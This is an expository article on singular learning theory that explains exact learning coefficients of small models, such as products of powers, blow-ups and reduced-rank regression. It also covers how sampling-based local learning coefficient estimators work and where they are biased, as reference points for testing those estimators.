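# Exact learning coefficients of small models as tests for estimators of neural network complexity

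## What the learning coefficient is and how it is calculated exactly

The learning coefficient, usually written λ, measures the complexity of the solution a statistical model has found. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop at the end of the twentieth century. Roughly, λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the required fit gets better. With a smaller λ, more parameter settings fit almost equally well, so specifying one of them takes less precision.

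AI safety researchers now estimate the learning coefficient, λ, in trained neural networks, mostly to follow how internal structure forms during training. They do this by random sampling near the trained parameters, but nobody knows the true value for realistic networks. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced an estimator that runs on large networks. They acknowledged that they could not calibrate it on ResNet18, an image classifier, because they did not know the true values. They could only compare estimates with one another. Such an estimator needs to be tested on models whose λ is known. For a few families of small models, mathematicians can use algebraic geometry to calculate λ as an exact fraction.

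### Models, truths and the excess loss

A model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The truth q(x) is the distribution that generates the data. The prior φ(w) is a density over parameters that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data are seen.

The expected loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over data x from the true distribution. The excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus the minimum of L. When some parameter reproduces the truth exactly, K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance one, K is half the average squared difference between the network's output and the true function's output. The parameters with K(w) = 0 then form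 the fibre, the set of all parameters that compute the true function.

Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. This matrix measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. The smallest example is a two-layer network with one weight per layer and no nonlinearity, which maps an input x to abx. If the true function is zero, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 computes it, and K(a, b) = a²b² up to a constant factor. The fibre is a pair of crossing lines, and moving along either line doesn't change the function the network computes. In a typical example from larger networks, given in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians (Levine, 2026), every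 weight that a layer places on one of its inputs is zero, so the weights in the previous layer that produce that input can take any values without affecting the output.

### The volume law and the free energy

Let V(ε) be the prior-weighted volume of the parameters whose excess loss K is below a tolerance ε. In a regular model, K is approximately quadratic near its single minimum, so these parameters fill an ellipsoid with axis lengths proportional to √ε. In d dimensions, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2).

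For the network abx, the region a²b² < ε lies along the two axes. On the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, direct integration gives its area as 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2, whereas the regular formula would give 1 for a model with two parameters, and the area has an extra logarithmic factor. At ε = 1/10,000, the region has an area of 0.22, out of the square's total of 4. For the regular bowl a² + b², the area would be about 0.0003.

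Watanabe proved that these are instances of one law. If K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point, and the prior is smooth and positive, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

with a constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold of K, or RLCT. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1; the network abx with true function zero has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Lau and colleagues give the exponent a reading in bits. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance costs λ extra bits of precision in the description of the parameter.

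The same two numbers govern Bayesian learning. Given n data points, the free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, assigns to the whole sample. Bayesians use it to compare models, and lower is better. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the expansion

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

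where L_n(w₀) is the average loss of an optimal parameter on the sample. The link with volume is short enough to sketch. With n data points, parameters whose excess loss is well below 1/n fit the sample about as well as the best one, and parameters far above it contribute almost nothing to the average. The average is therefore about e^(−n·L_n(w₀)) times V(1/n). Put ε = 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and λ log n − (m−1) log log n comes out. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, the term that the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, charges for parameters. The coefficient also fixes how well Bayesian prediction generalises: the expected excess loss on fresh data is λ/n to leading order.

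Watanabe's theorem assumes that the mean of the log-likelihood ratio controls its variance. This holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

λ measures the complexity of a function as one particular model represents it. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, which blends a simple function f₁ with a complicated lookup table f₂. The model equals the lookup table at w = 0, where K grows like w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. It equals the simple function at w = 1, where K grows quadratically and λ is 1/2, so the lookup table is the simpler of the two by this measure.

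### Reading λ off a product of powers

Exact calculation rests on a case in which the answer is immediate. Suppose that in some coordinates u₁, …, u_d the excess loss is a product of even powers,

K = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

and that the volume element carries a factor |u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. This second factor is the Jacobian determinant, the amount by which the change from the original parameters to the new coordinates stretches volume. Then

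λ = the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where a coordinate with k_j = 0 does not count, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for the smallest ratio.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves the formula from a convergence test. The learning coefficient λ is the value of c at which the integral of K^(−c) over the parameters first diverges as c increases. In product coordinates, this integral splits into one-variable integrals of u_j^(h_j − 2k_j c). Each is finite near zero exactly when its exponent exceeds −1, so the j-th integral diverges when c reaches (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and λ is the smallest of these values. If several integrals diverge at that value, each contributes a factor to the divergence, which produces the logarithms in the volume law.

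Lau and colleagues use K = w₁²w₂⁴ as an illustration. It is already a product, with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, so it needs no change of coordinates and both h's are zero. The ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Direct integration over the square [−1, 1]² confirms this. The area where K < ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and for small ε the first term dominates, so halving the area requires reducing ε by a factor of about sixteen.

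This polynomial is also the excess loss of a neural network. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a single neuron that multiplies its input by a, raises the result to the power r and multiplies by b. When the true function is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2r) and λ = 1/(2r). A squaring neuron has r = 2, which gives the 1/4 just found. For any other true function that the neuron can compute, λ is 1/2.

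Most excess losses are not products, and one of the simplest examples is K = x² + y⁴. The remedy is a blow-up, a substitution that replaces the problem point with the set of all directions through it. No single coordinate system covers all directions, so blowing up a point in the plane produces two overlapping coordinate systems, called charts.

In the first chart, x = p and y = pq, so K = p² + p⁴q⁴ = p²(1 + p²q⁴). The bracket is never zero, so it changes volumes only by bounded factors and does not affect λ. The factor p² gives k = 1 and the Jacobian |p| gives h = 1, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

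The second chart uses x = pq and y = q, which gives K = p²q² + q⁴ = q²(p² + q²) with Jacobian |q|. The factor p² + q² is still a sum that vanishes at p = q = 0, so this point needs another blow-up. That blow-up substitutes p = s, q = st in one chart and p = st, q = t in the other. The total Jacobian in each chart is the product of the Jacobians of the two steps.

| Substitution overall | K | Jacobian | Ratios |
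|---|---|---|---|
| x = p, y = pq | p²(1 + p²q⁴) | \|p\| | p: 1 |
| x = s²t, y = st | s⁴t²(1 + t²) | s²\|t\| | s: 3/4, t: 1 |
| x = st², y = t | t⁴(1 + s²) | t² | t: 3/4 |

Every row is now a product of powers times a factor that never vanishes. The smallest ratio is 3/4 and no chart attains it twice, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. The area of the region x² + y⁴ < ε confirms this. The region is about √ε wide in x and ε^(1/4) wide in y, so its area scales as ε^(3/4). Although the fibre is a single point and no two parameters are equivalent, the coefficient is below the regular value of 1 because the loss is flatter than quadratic in the y direction.

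### Rules that shorten the work

A few general properties make it unnecessary to repeat such substitutions from scratch for every model. Watanabe lists these properties, and *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) proves several of them with their multiplicities.

If K is a sum of functions of separate variables, K(x, y) = K₁(x) + K₂(y), the Bayesian integral of e^(−nK) factors into two and the powers of n multiply, so the learning coefficient is λ₁ + λ₂ and the multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1. For example, x² + y⁴ has learning coefficient 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. For a product K₁(x)K₂(y), the learning coefficient is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, and if the two are equal, the multiplicities add. So a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

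Most of the calculations for model families with known values rely on a third rule. Suppose that K lies between two positive constant multiples of f₁² + … + f_r², where the f's are analytic functions of the parameters, for instance the entries of a matrix that must vanish. Then λ and m depend only on the ideal that the f's generate, which is the set of all sums h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r with analytic coefficients h. One can therefore replace the f's with any simpler set that generates the same ideal. For example, in x² + (x + y²)², the functions x and x + y² generate the same ideal as x and y², so λ is again 3/4 and no new blow-up is necessary. In a short proof, Lin writes each new generator as a combination of the old ones, then uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to bound one sum of squares by a multiple of the other.

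Aoyagi applies the same idea to regression. If the network's error is a polynomial in the input, K lies between two multiples of the sum of that polynomial's squared coefficients. This holds for any input distribution whose density is continuous and positive on the region it covers, so λ can be calculated without knowing the distribution. The prior does not affect λ either, wherever it is positive, and Lau and colleagues show that smooth invertible changes of parameters do not change λ.

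Conventions differ by factors of two, which matters when checking an estimator against published values. Lin's threshold for an ideal is 2λ. Other authors write the exponents of K as k where the formula above has 2k, and so omit the 2 from the denominator.

### Local and global coefficients

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a parameter w* is the exponent in the same law when V(ε) counts only parameters in a small ball around w*, instead of all parameters. The loss at w* must be the lowest in the ball. The LLC is defined at any local minimum, including one that does not compute the true function; K then measures how far the loss exceeds its value at w*.

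The LLC can change along a fibre. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the fibre consists of the two axes. Near the point w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, the factor w₁² is roughly constant, so K behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. Near w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, K behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2, even though the model computes exactly the same function at both points. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima, here 1/4, because for small ε the region with the smallest exponent holds nearly all the volume.

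This matters for testing estimators because theorems usually state the global coefficient, whereas a sampler that starts from a trained network measures the LLC at the point where training stopped. On w₁²w₂⁴, a sampler at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 should return 1/2, and 1/4 would be an error even though it is the model's published coefficient. Finding the global coefficient from local ones is also difficult. Yuki Kurumadani's earlier paper, *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024), points out that the LLC at any one point of the fibre bounds the global coefficient from above, but establishing equality requires checking every point. Lin calls finding the point with the smallest LLC a difficult problem in its own right, and conjectured that this point lies where K vanishes to the highest order.

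Points at the edge of the allowed parameter region need separate treatment because the threshold there can depend on the shape of the region. For example, Lin computes the threshold of xy² at the origin over two wedges of the positive quadrant and gets 2/3 where x ≤ y and 1/2 where y ≤ x.

### Half-codimension

The half-codimension is a quick guess at the LLC that requires no blow-up. At a point where the fibre is a smooth curve or surface, it is half the number of independent directions that lead away from the fibre. For the network abx with true function x, the fibre is the hyperbola ab = 1. One independent direction leads away from it, so the half-codimension is 1/2.

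Half the codimension of the fibre is always an upper bound on the learning coefficient. The excess loss K is never negative and is zero on the fibre, so it grows no faster than a multiple of the squared distance from the fibre. By Watanabe's comparison rule, a smaller excess loss cannot have a larger coefficient. Where the fibre crosses itself, half the codimension of any smooth piece that passes nearby is still an upper bound, because the ball around the crossing contains part of that piece.

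The LLC equals the half-codimension if K rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the fibre. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calls such cases "minimally singular". These cases are weak tests of an estimator, because ordinary linear algebra gives the same answer as half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If K is flatter than quadratic in some direction, the LLC is less than the half-codimension. For example, the LLC is 1/4 rather than 1/2 for w₁²w₂⁴ near w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, and 3/4 rather than 1 for x² + y⁴ at the origin.

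Graziani proves a theorem that makes the distinction precise for networks with polynomial activations. It uses the rank of the derivative of the map from parameters to functions, which counts the independent ways in which a small change of parameters changes the function. If the rank takes its largest possible value at every point of the fibre, λ is half that rank and m = 1. A drop in rank can lower the coefficient. If the network has no redundant units at a given parameter, d parameters remain after discounting the network's symmetries, and the rank there is r < d, then the LLC is at most (d + r)/4, which is strictly below d/2. The same inequality holds for sums of squares in general, and for x² + y⁴, with d = 2 and r = 1, the bound equals the exact value, 3/4.

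Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, reports that his earlier formula, which applies only at nonsingular points of the fibre, gives upper bounds for three-layer networks that are sometimes far above the known coefficients. The low values occur at singular points, such as those where the fibre crosses itself.

### Why exact values are rare

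In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that every analytic function has a resolution of singularities. This is a change of coordinates that makes the function, in each chart, a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that never vanishes. Every analytic K therefore has a rational learning coefficient λ, which can be found by a finite sequence of blow-ups. All resolutions of the same K give the same λ and m.

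The theorem doesn't provide a practical recipe for models with many parameters. Blowing up a point in d dimensions produces d charts, each of which may need further blow-ups. With 100 parameters, three rounds can produce a million charts. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) call the explicit computation "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". Lin had already found in 2010 that the statistical problems were too big for existing programs for resolving singularities.

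For some functions, the Newton polyhedron of K gives λ directly. Each monomial of K corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its exponents, and the polyhedron is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal enters it at a point (δ, …, δ), and Lin shows that 1/δ is an upper bound on λ, with equality under a nondegeneracy condition. For x² + y⁴, the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the diagonal enters at δ = 4/3, so 1/δ = 3/4, which equals λ. For (x + y)², the diagonal enters at δ = 1, but the substitution u = x + y shows that λ = 1/2. Aoyagi lists this kind of degeneracy among the reasons why learning models are hard, along with the fact that their singular points come in continuous families. Pure mathematics offers statisticians limited help because most of the work there concerns complex numbers. Over the complex numbers, the threshold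 of a single function never exceeds 1, while the real excess loss x² + y² + z² has λ = 3/2.

Exact calculation has mostly succeeded for families in which someone found a pattern of substitutions that works for every size. These include reduced-rank regression, deep linear networks, restricted Boltzmann machines, naive Bayesian networks and factor analysis. Mixture models and three-layer networks have exact values in some cases and only bounds in others. Kurumadani notes that broadly applicable formulas are still missing for three-layer networks with general analytic activations. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have the first algorithm that always terminates with the exact LLC, and it covers models with two parameters whose K is equivalent to a polynomial. For everything else researchers use sampling, which Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) made possible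 even when the true distribution is unknown.

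## How the coefficient is estimated by sampling

Researchers estimate λ by randomly sampling parameters near those of a trained network, favouring ones with low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If λ is small, many low-loss parameters lie near the trained one, and the average rise is small too. Watanabe proved the theorem behind this method for whole models, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of one trained parameter.

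### Watanabe's criterion

Let L_n(w) be the average loss on a sample of n data points. The tempered posterior has density proportional to φ(w)e^(−nβL_n(w)), where φ is the prior and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Lowering β flattens it, and at β = 0 it equals the prior.

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe starts from the function F(β) = −log ∫ e^(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw. F(0) is zero, F(1) is the free energy F_n, and F′(β) is the mean of nL_n(w) under the posterior tempered at β. By the mean value theorem, F_n equals that mean at some β* between 0 and 1. The mean falls as β rises, so there is only one such β*, and Watanabe proves that β* log n tends to 1 as n grows. He defines the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) as the mean of nL_n(w) at β = 1/log n, so a single sampling run at this β approximates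 the free energy.

To leading order, the same mean is nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, where w₀ is an optimal parameter. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) from the mean and multiplying by β therefore gives λ. In a regular model, for example, each of the d parameters adds 1/(2β) to the mean, so λ = d/2.

### The estimator for trained networks

Lau and colleagues apply this formula around a trained parameter w*:

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

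E is the average over the density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The second term in the exponent is the localising prior, a Gaussian pull towards w* of strength γ.

To draw samples from this density, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to minibatch gradient steps. With step size ε, the update is

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η,

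where L_B is the average loss on a minibatch B and η is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Set β = 1/log n and start the chain at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch, compute its loss at the current w and record it.
3. Update w with the gradient of the same minibatch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, then discard the early part of the record, called the burn-in.
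5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the full-data loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Each sample takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Other samplers can also estimate the average. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same estimator with the No-U-Turn sampler, which sets its path lengths automatically.

### What the theory covers

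Watanabe's theorem covers exact averages over a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) state the local version in *From Global to Local*. If w* has the lowest loss in a compact neighbourhood, and no parameter there with the same loss has a smaller LLC, then λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased as n grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that a version of the estimator restricted to a neighbourhood converges in probability to the local coefficient.

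The practical algorithm departs from the assumptions of these theorems in three ways. First, the Gaussian prior never reaches zero, so it does not confine the average to a compact set. Lau and colleagues prove that their version still converges to some coefficient, but they only conjecture that this coefficient is the LLC, under conditions on γ that they do not specify. Second, SGLD replaces the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and does not correct for its finite step size. Third, a chain of finite length may stop before its samples represent the density, and existing convergence guarantees for SGLD do not cover even simple models such as deep linear networks.

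### Bias from a finite amount of data

Even a perfect sampler gives a biased answer when n is finite. To isolate this error, replace the sample loss with the exact excess loss K and write b for nβ. Let Z(b) be the integral of e^(−bK) over the prior. Watanabe's proof uses the fact that, for large b,

Z(b) ≈ C b^(−λ) (log b)^(m−1).

The mean of K under the tempered posterior is −d(log Z)/db, which is λ/b − (m−1)/(b log b). Multiplying by b gives

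λ̂ ≈ λ − (m−1)/log(nβ).

The following numbers come from direct calculation, not from a published source. The function K = x²y² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With n = 10⁶, nβ is about 72,400 and its logarithm is 11.2, so the formula predicts a shift of −0.09. For a flat prior on the square [−1, 1]², the integral gives a shift of −0.076, so the estimator returns 0.42 instead of 0.5. The shift shrinks very slowly as n grows, and halving the value predicted by the formula takes about 10¹¹ data points.

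Noise in the data also adds error. Watanabe's theorem contains a random term that, when the model can represent the truth, gives λ̂ a standard deviation of at most about √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 1/2 and n = 10⁶, this bound is about 0.13. The term vanishes for some singularities, including x²y². Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, also identifies a systematic term, the singular fluctuation ν. It lowers the estimate by about ν/log n when λ̂ uses the loss at the true parameter as its baseline. In a regular model ν equals λ, so the estimate is about 7% too low at n = 10⁶.

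In practice the baseline is the loss at a trained parameter, which fits the sample better than the true parameter does. The lower baseline raises λ̂. In a regular model this increase cancels the effect of ν, but Watanabe warns that the gap between the two losses can be much larger in singular models.

### The effect of the localising prior

For K = w^(2k) with a flat prior on the whole line, substituting u = b^(1/(2k))w shows that Z(b) is exactly a constant times b^(−1/(2k)). The estimator then returns the true value 1/(2k) at every temperature. The localising prior breaks this exactness. Integration by parts gives

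λ̂ = 1/(2k) − γE[w²]/(2k),

so the prior always lowers the estimate, and it does so most in flat directions, where w wanders furthest. These calculations, and the rest in this subsection, do not come from a published source. With n = 10⁶ and γ = 1, the reduction is negligible for w², 0.13% for w⁴ and about 8% for w¹⁶.

A weak prior causes a different problem. The Gaussian is positive everywhere, so as n grows at fixed γ, perfect samples concentrate on the part of the fibre with the smallest coefficient, however far it is from w*. On w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at (0, 1) but 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0, which is a distance of 1 away. The table compares (0, 1) with the crossing of x²y², using perfect sampling at n = 10⁶. The true LLC is 0.5 in both columns.

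| γ | x²y² at the origin | w₁²w₂⁴ at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Raising γ corrects the estimate at the second point and spoils it at the first, so no single value of γ suits both.

### Errors of the sampler

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough in the available steps and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate λ̂ or make the chain diverge.

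A single quadratic direction, K = hw²/2, shows both effects. This is again a direct calculation, not a published result, and it uses full gradients. With a = nβh + γ, the SGLD update multiplies w by 1 − εa/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the long-run variance of w is (1/a)/(1 − εa/4) instead of the correct 1/a. At εa = 0.4 the direction's contribution to λ̂ is therefore 11% too high, and at εa = 4 the chain diverges. After t steps from w*, the variance is about 1 − e^(−aεt) times its long-run value. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest determines how many steps the chain needs.

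In a direction where the loss does not change, the chain's spread after t steps is about √(εt), until the prior limits it to 1/√γ. When Lau and colleagues tested deep linear networks, they used γ = 1 and values of εt between 0.001 and 0.005, so the spread was only 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 1 under the prior. The samples stayed local because the chain was short, and the prior hardly mattered. This can help, because a chain that starts at (0, 1) on w₁²w₂⁴ and travels so little never reaches the points that lower the perfectly sampled average to 0.25. But the result then depends on the chain's length as well as on the stated density. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what determines the region that such chains explore as central to explaining why they work.

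Estimating the gradient from a minibatch adds noise to each SGLD step. If s² is the variance of one example's gradient in some direction and the batch holds M examples, the variance of this extra noise is ε(nβ)²s²/(4M) times that of the noise SGLD adds deliberately. The extra noise acts like a higher temperature and tends to raise λ̂.

Lau and colleagues checked for this effect on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. They compared SGLD on batches of 32 with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses full gradients and rejects some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. The two estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. However, the network itself generated the labels without noise, so every example's gradient was zero at w*. Real data with noisy labels would be a harder test of the minibatch approximation. The network's true λ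 was also unknown, so an error common to both methods would have gone undetected.

### Diagnostics and settings

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that it is hard to judge whether SGLD chains have converged without known values, and that tuning the chains can take considerable resources. Lau and colleagues recommend watching the recorded loss, which should rise and then level off. Even a slow upward slope can mean that the estimate is far too low. In their tests on deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

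Their second check uses the acceptance probability from MALA. They compute it for a fraction of the SGLD steps, without rejecting any, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Lower values indicate numerical error and are a reason to reduce the step size, though their appendix accidentally gives the opposite advice. Higher values mean that larger steps could save time.

A negative estimate means the chain found parameters with lower loss than w*, either because w* was not a minimum or because the chain moved to a region of lower loss. A larger γ can prevent this, but too large a value overwhelms the loss gradient. For problematic chains, Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and running the chain longer.

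Work on transformers often departs from these values. Lau and colleagues themselves used γ = 100 and β = 1/log 100 for a small language model. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, with eight chains of 4,000 steps, the first 2,500 of which are burn-in. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers choose inverse temperatures other than 1/log n because SGLD behaves better there. This increases the finite-data bias. At nβ = 30, perfect sampling for x²y² on the square [−1, 1]² would give an estimate of 0.31, while the exact coefficient is 0.5.

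### How to score an estimator

When the true λ is available, four scores from Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark describe how well a method works:

- **Relative error** is (λ − λ̂)/λ. A positive value means that the estimate is too low.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation of the relative error across test networks.
- **Share of failed runs** is the fraction of chains that end in an undefined number, usually because they diverged.
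- **Order preservation rate** is the fraction of all pairs of estimates whose order matches the order of the true values.

The order preservation rate matters because many applications only track whether the LLC rises or falls during training. An estimator that is always 20% too low would have a poor relative error but a perfect order preservation rate. The share of failed runs should be reported with the other scores, because a method can look accurate if the averages omit the chains that diverged.

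Relative error also makes small absolute errors hard to see in large models. The predicted shift of 0.09 for x²y² is 18% of the true value, but it would be less than 0.01% of a coefficient of 1,000. Small models are therefore better for detecting the bias from multiplicity, and large models are better for detecting sampler failures.

### Other estimators and bounds

Several estimators do not need the baseline L_n(w*). Watanabe's estimator takes the difference between the means of nL_n at two inverse temperatures and divides it by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂, so the baseline cancels. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, point out that with finite data the mean loss need not be linear in 1/β, which makes such methods sensitive to the choice of temperatures. They fit a quadratic in 1/β instead of a line.

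*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) estimates λ from the variance of the loss rather than its mean. The estimator is β² times the variance of nL_n(w) under the tempered posterior, with β proportional to 1/log n. This formula comes from differentiating λ/β, the leading part of the mean, with respect to β. Imai proves that the estimator converges to λ, with an error of order 1/√(log n) for one dataset, and reduces the spread of the estimates by averaging over many simulated datasets.

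Estimating λ from the variance does not remove the bias from multiplicity. Differentiating the formula for Z(b) twice gives λ − (m−1)/log b − (m−1)/(log b)², slightly lower than the estimate from the mean. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) notes that the method is also more sensitive to outlying samples, which affect it quadratically. The paper proposes an estimator with no β to tune and reports that it has a lower variance than Watanabe's and Imai's estimators.

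The Hessian provides bounds without sampling. If it has rank r at a minimum with d parameters, then

r/2 ≤ LLC ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The upper bound equals (d + r)/4, the same as Graziani's bound for polynomial networks. The proof uses a change of coordinates to write K as the sum of r squares and a remainder g in the other d − r variables. The squares contribute r/2, which gives the lower bound. The remainder is never negative and has no quadratic part, so near the minimum it is at most a constant multiple of the fourth power of the distance to the minimum. Its learning coefficient is therefore at most (d − r)/4.

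For a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 100,000, the bounds on the coefficient are 50,000 and 275,000. This range is too wide to replace an estimate, but it can be used to detect a badly wrong one. In practice, even the rank depends on the threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero.

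## Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression is linear regression in which the coefficient matrix has at most a chosen rank. It is equivalent to a neural network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Mathematicians know its learning coefficient for every layer size and every true function, and these values are the most complete reference set for any model with hidden units.

The network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs:

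y = BAx + noise,

where A is an H × N matrix, B is an M × H matrix and the noise is Gaussian with variance one. It has d = H(M + N) parameters. The true matrix B\*A\* has rank r, which is at most H. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, writes the excess loss as K = ½E‖(BA − B\*A\*)x‖². If no input is a linear combination of the others, K lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared entries of BA − B\*A\*. The fibre is therefore the set of pairs with BA = B\*A\*. The model is always singular, because replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ changes nothing for any invertible matrix G.

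### The theorem

*Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) gives λ and its multiplicity m for all M, N, H and r. In the first two rows of the table, "balanced" means that N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N.

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, M + N + H + r even | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 | 1 |
| Balanced, M + N + H + r odd | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 + 1/8 | 2 |
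| N + r > M + H | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| M + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| H + r > M + N | MN/2 | 1 |

Ordinary regression with an unrestricted M × N matrix has learning coefficient MN/2, and the coefficient of a factorised model never exceeds this, however many hidden units it has. With six inputs, six outputs and true rank 3, λ reaches 18 at H = 8 and stays there as H increases, although d/2 is already 48 and keeps growing.

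Aoyagi has since studied linear networks with more layers. Some of the values also hold for non-negative matrix factorisation, where no entry of A or B may be negative. *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* (2026) proves that λ is r(M + N − r)/2, as in reduced-rank regression, when H and the smallest number of non-negative factors that can produce the true matrix both equal r.

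### How the resolution works

The calculation begins by removing the true rank. Changes of basis for the inputs and outputs turn the true matrix into one with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Near any point of the fibre, a change of basis among the hidden units then splits K, up to constant factors, into two separate parts. One part is a sum of r(M + N − r) squared coordinates. The other is the excess loss of a smaller network whose M, N and H have each fallen by r and whose true function is zero. By the sum rule,

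λ(M, N, H, r) = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ(M − r, N − r, H − r, 0).

It remains to resolve ‖BA‖² when the true matrix is zero. First blow up the set A = 0, by writing A = aA′ with one entry of A′ equal to 1. This set has HN vanishing coordinates, so the Jacobian is a^(HN−1) and the ratio for a is HN/2. The entry 1 then serves to eliminate the rest of its row and column, which leaves

K ≈ a²(‖b‖² + ‖B″A″‖²)

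up to constant factors. Here b is a column of M free coordinates, B″ has lost one column, and A″ has lost one row and one column. The next blow-up has its centre where b and A″ both vanish, which takes M + (H − 1)(N − 1) conditions. The same elimination follows, and so on. After k rounds the new ratio is

[kM + (H − k)(N − k)]/2,

and λ is the smallest of these values for k from 0 to the smaller of H and N.

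This also explains the parity condition. The expression is quadratic in k and has its minimum at k = (H + N − M)/2. If that is a whole number within the range, only one value of k minimizes the expression, and m = 1. If it is halfway between two whole numbers in the range, both minimize the expression equally, which gives m = 2 and adds the 1/8. The last three rows of the theorem are the cases where the minimum lies outside the range.

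The ratios also have a geometric meaning. For each k, the fibre BA = 0 contains the pairs (A, B) in which A sends every input into a k-dimensional space of hidden activations and B sends that space to zero. Half the codimension of this set is [kM + (H − k)(N − k)]/2. The global coefficient is therefore half the codimension of the fibre's largest component.

Kurumadani checked one case without a blow-up. With one input, two hidden units, two outputs and true rank 1, every point of the fibre is nonsingular and two independent directions lead away from the fibre, so λ = 1 and m = 1, which matches the theorem.

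### The network with two units in each layer

With M = N = H = 2 there are eight parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 4. The theorem gives much lower values:

| True rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
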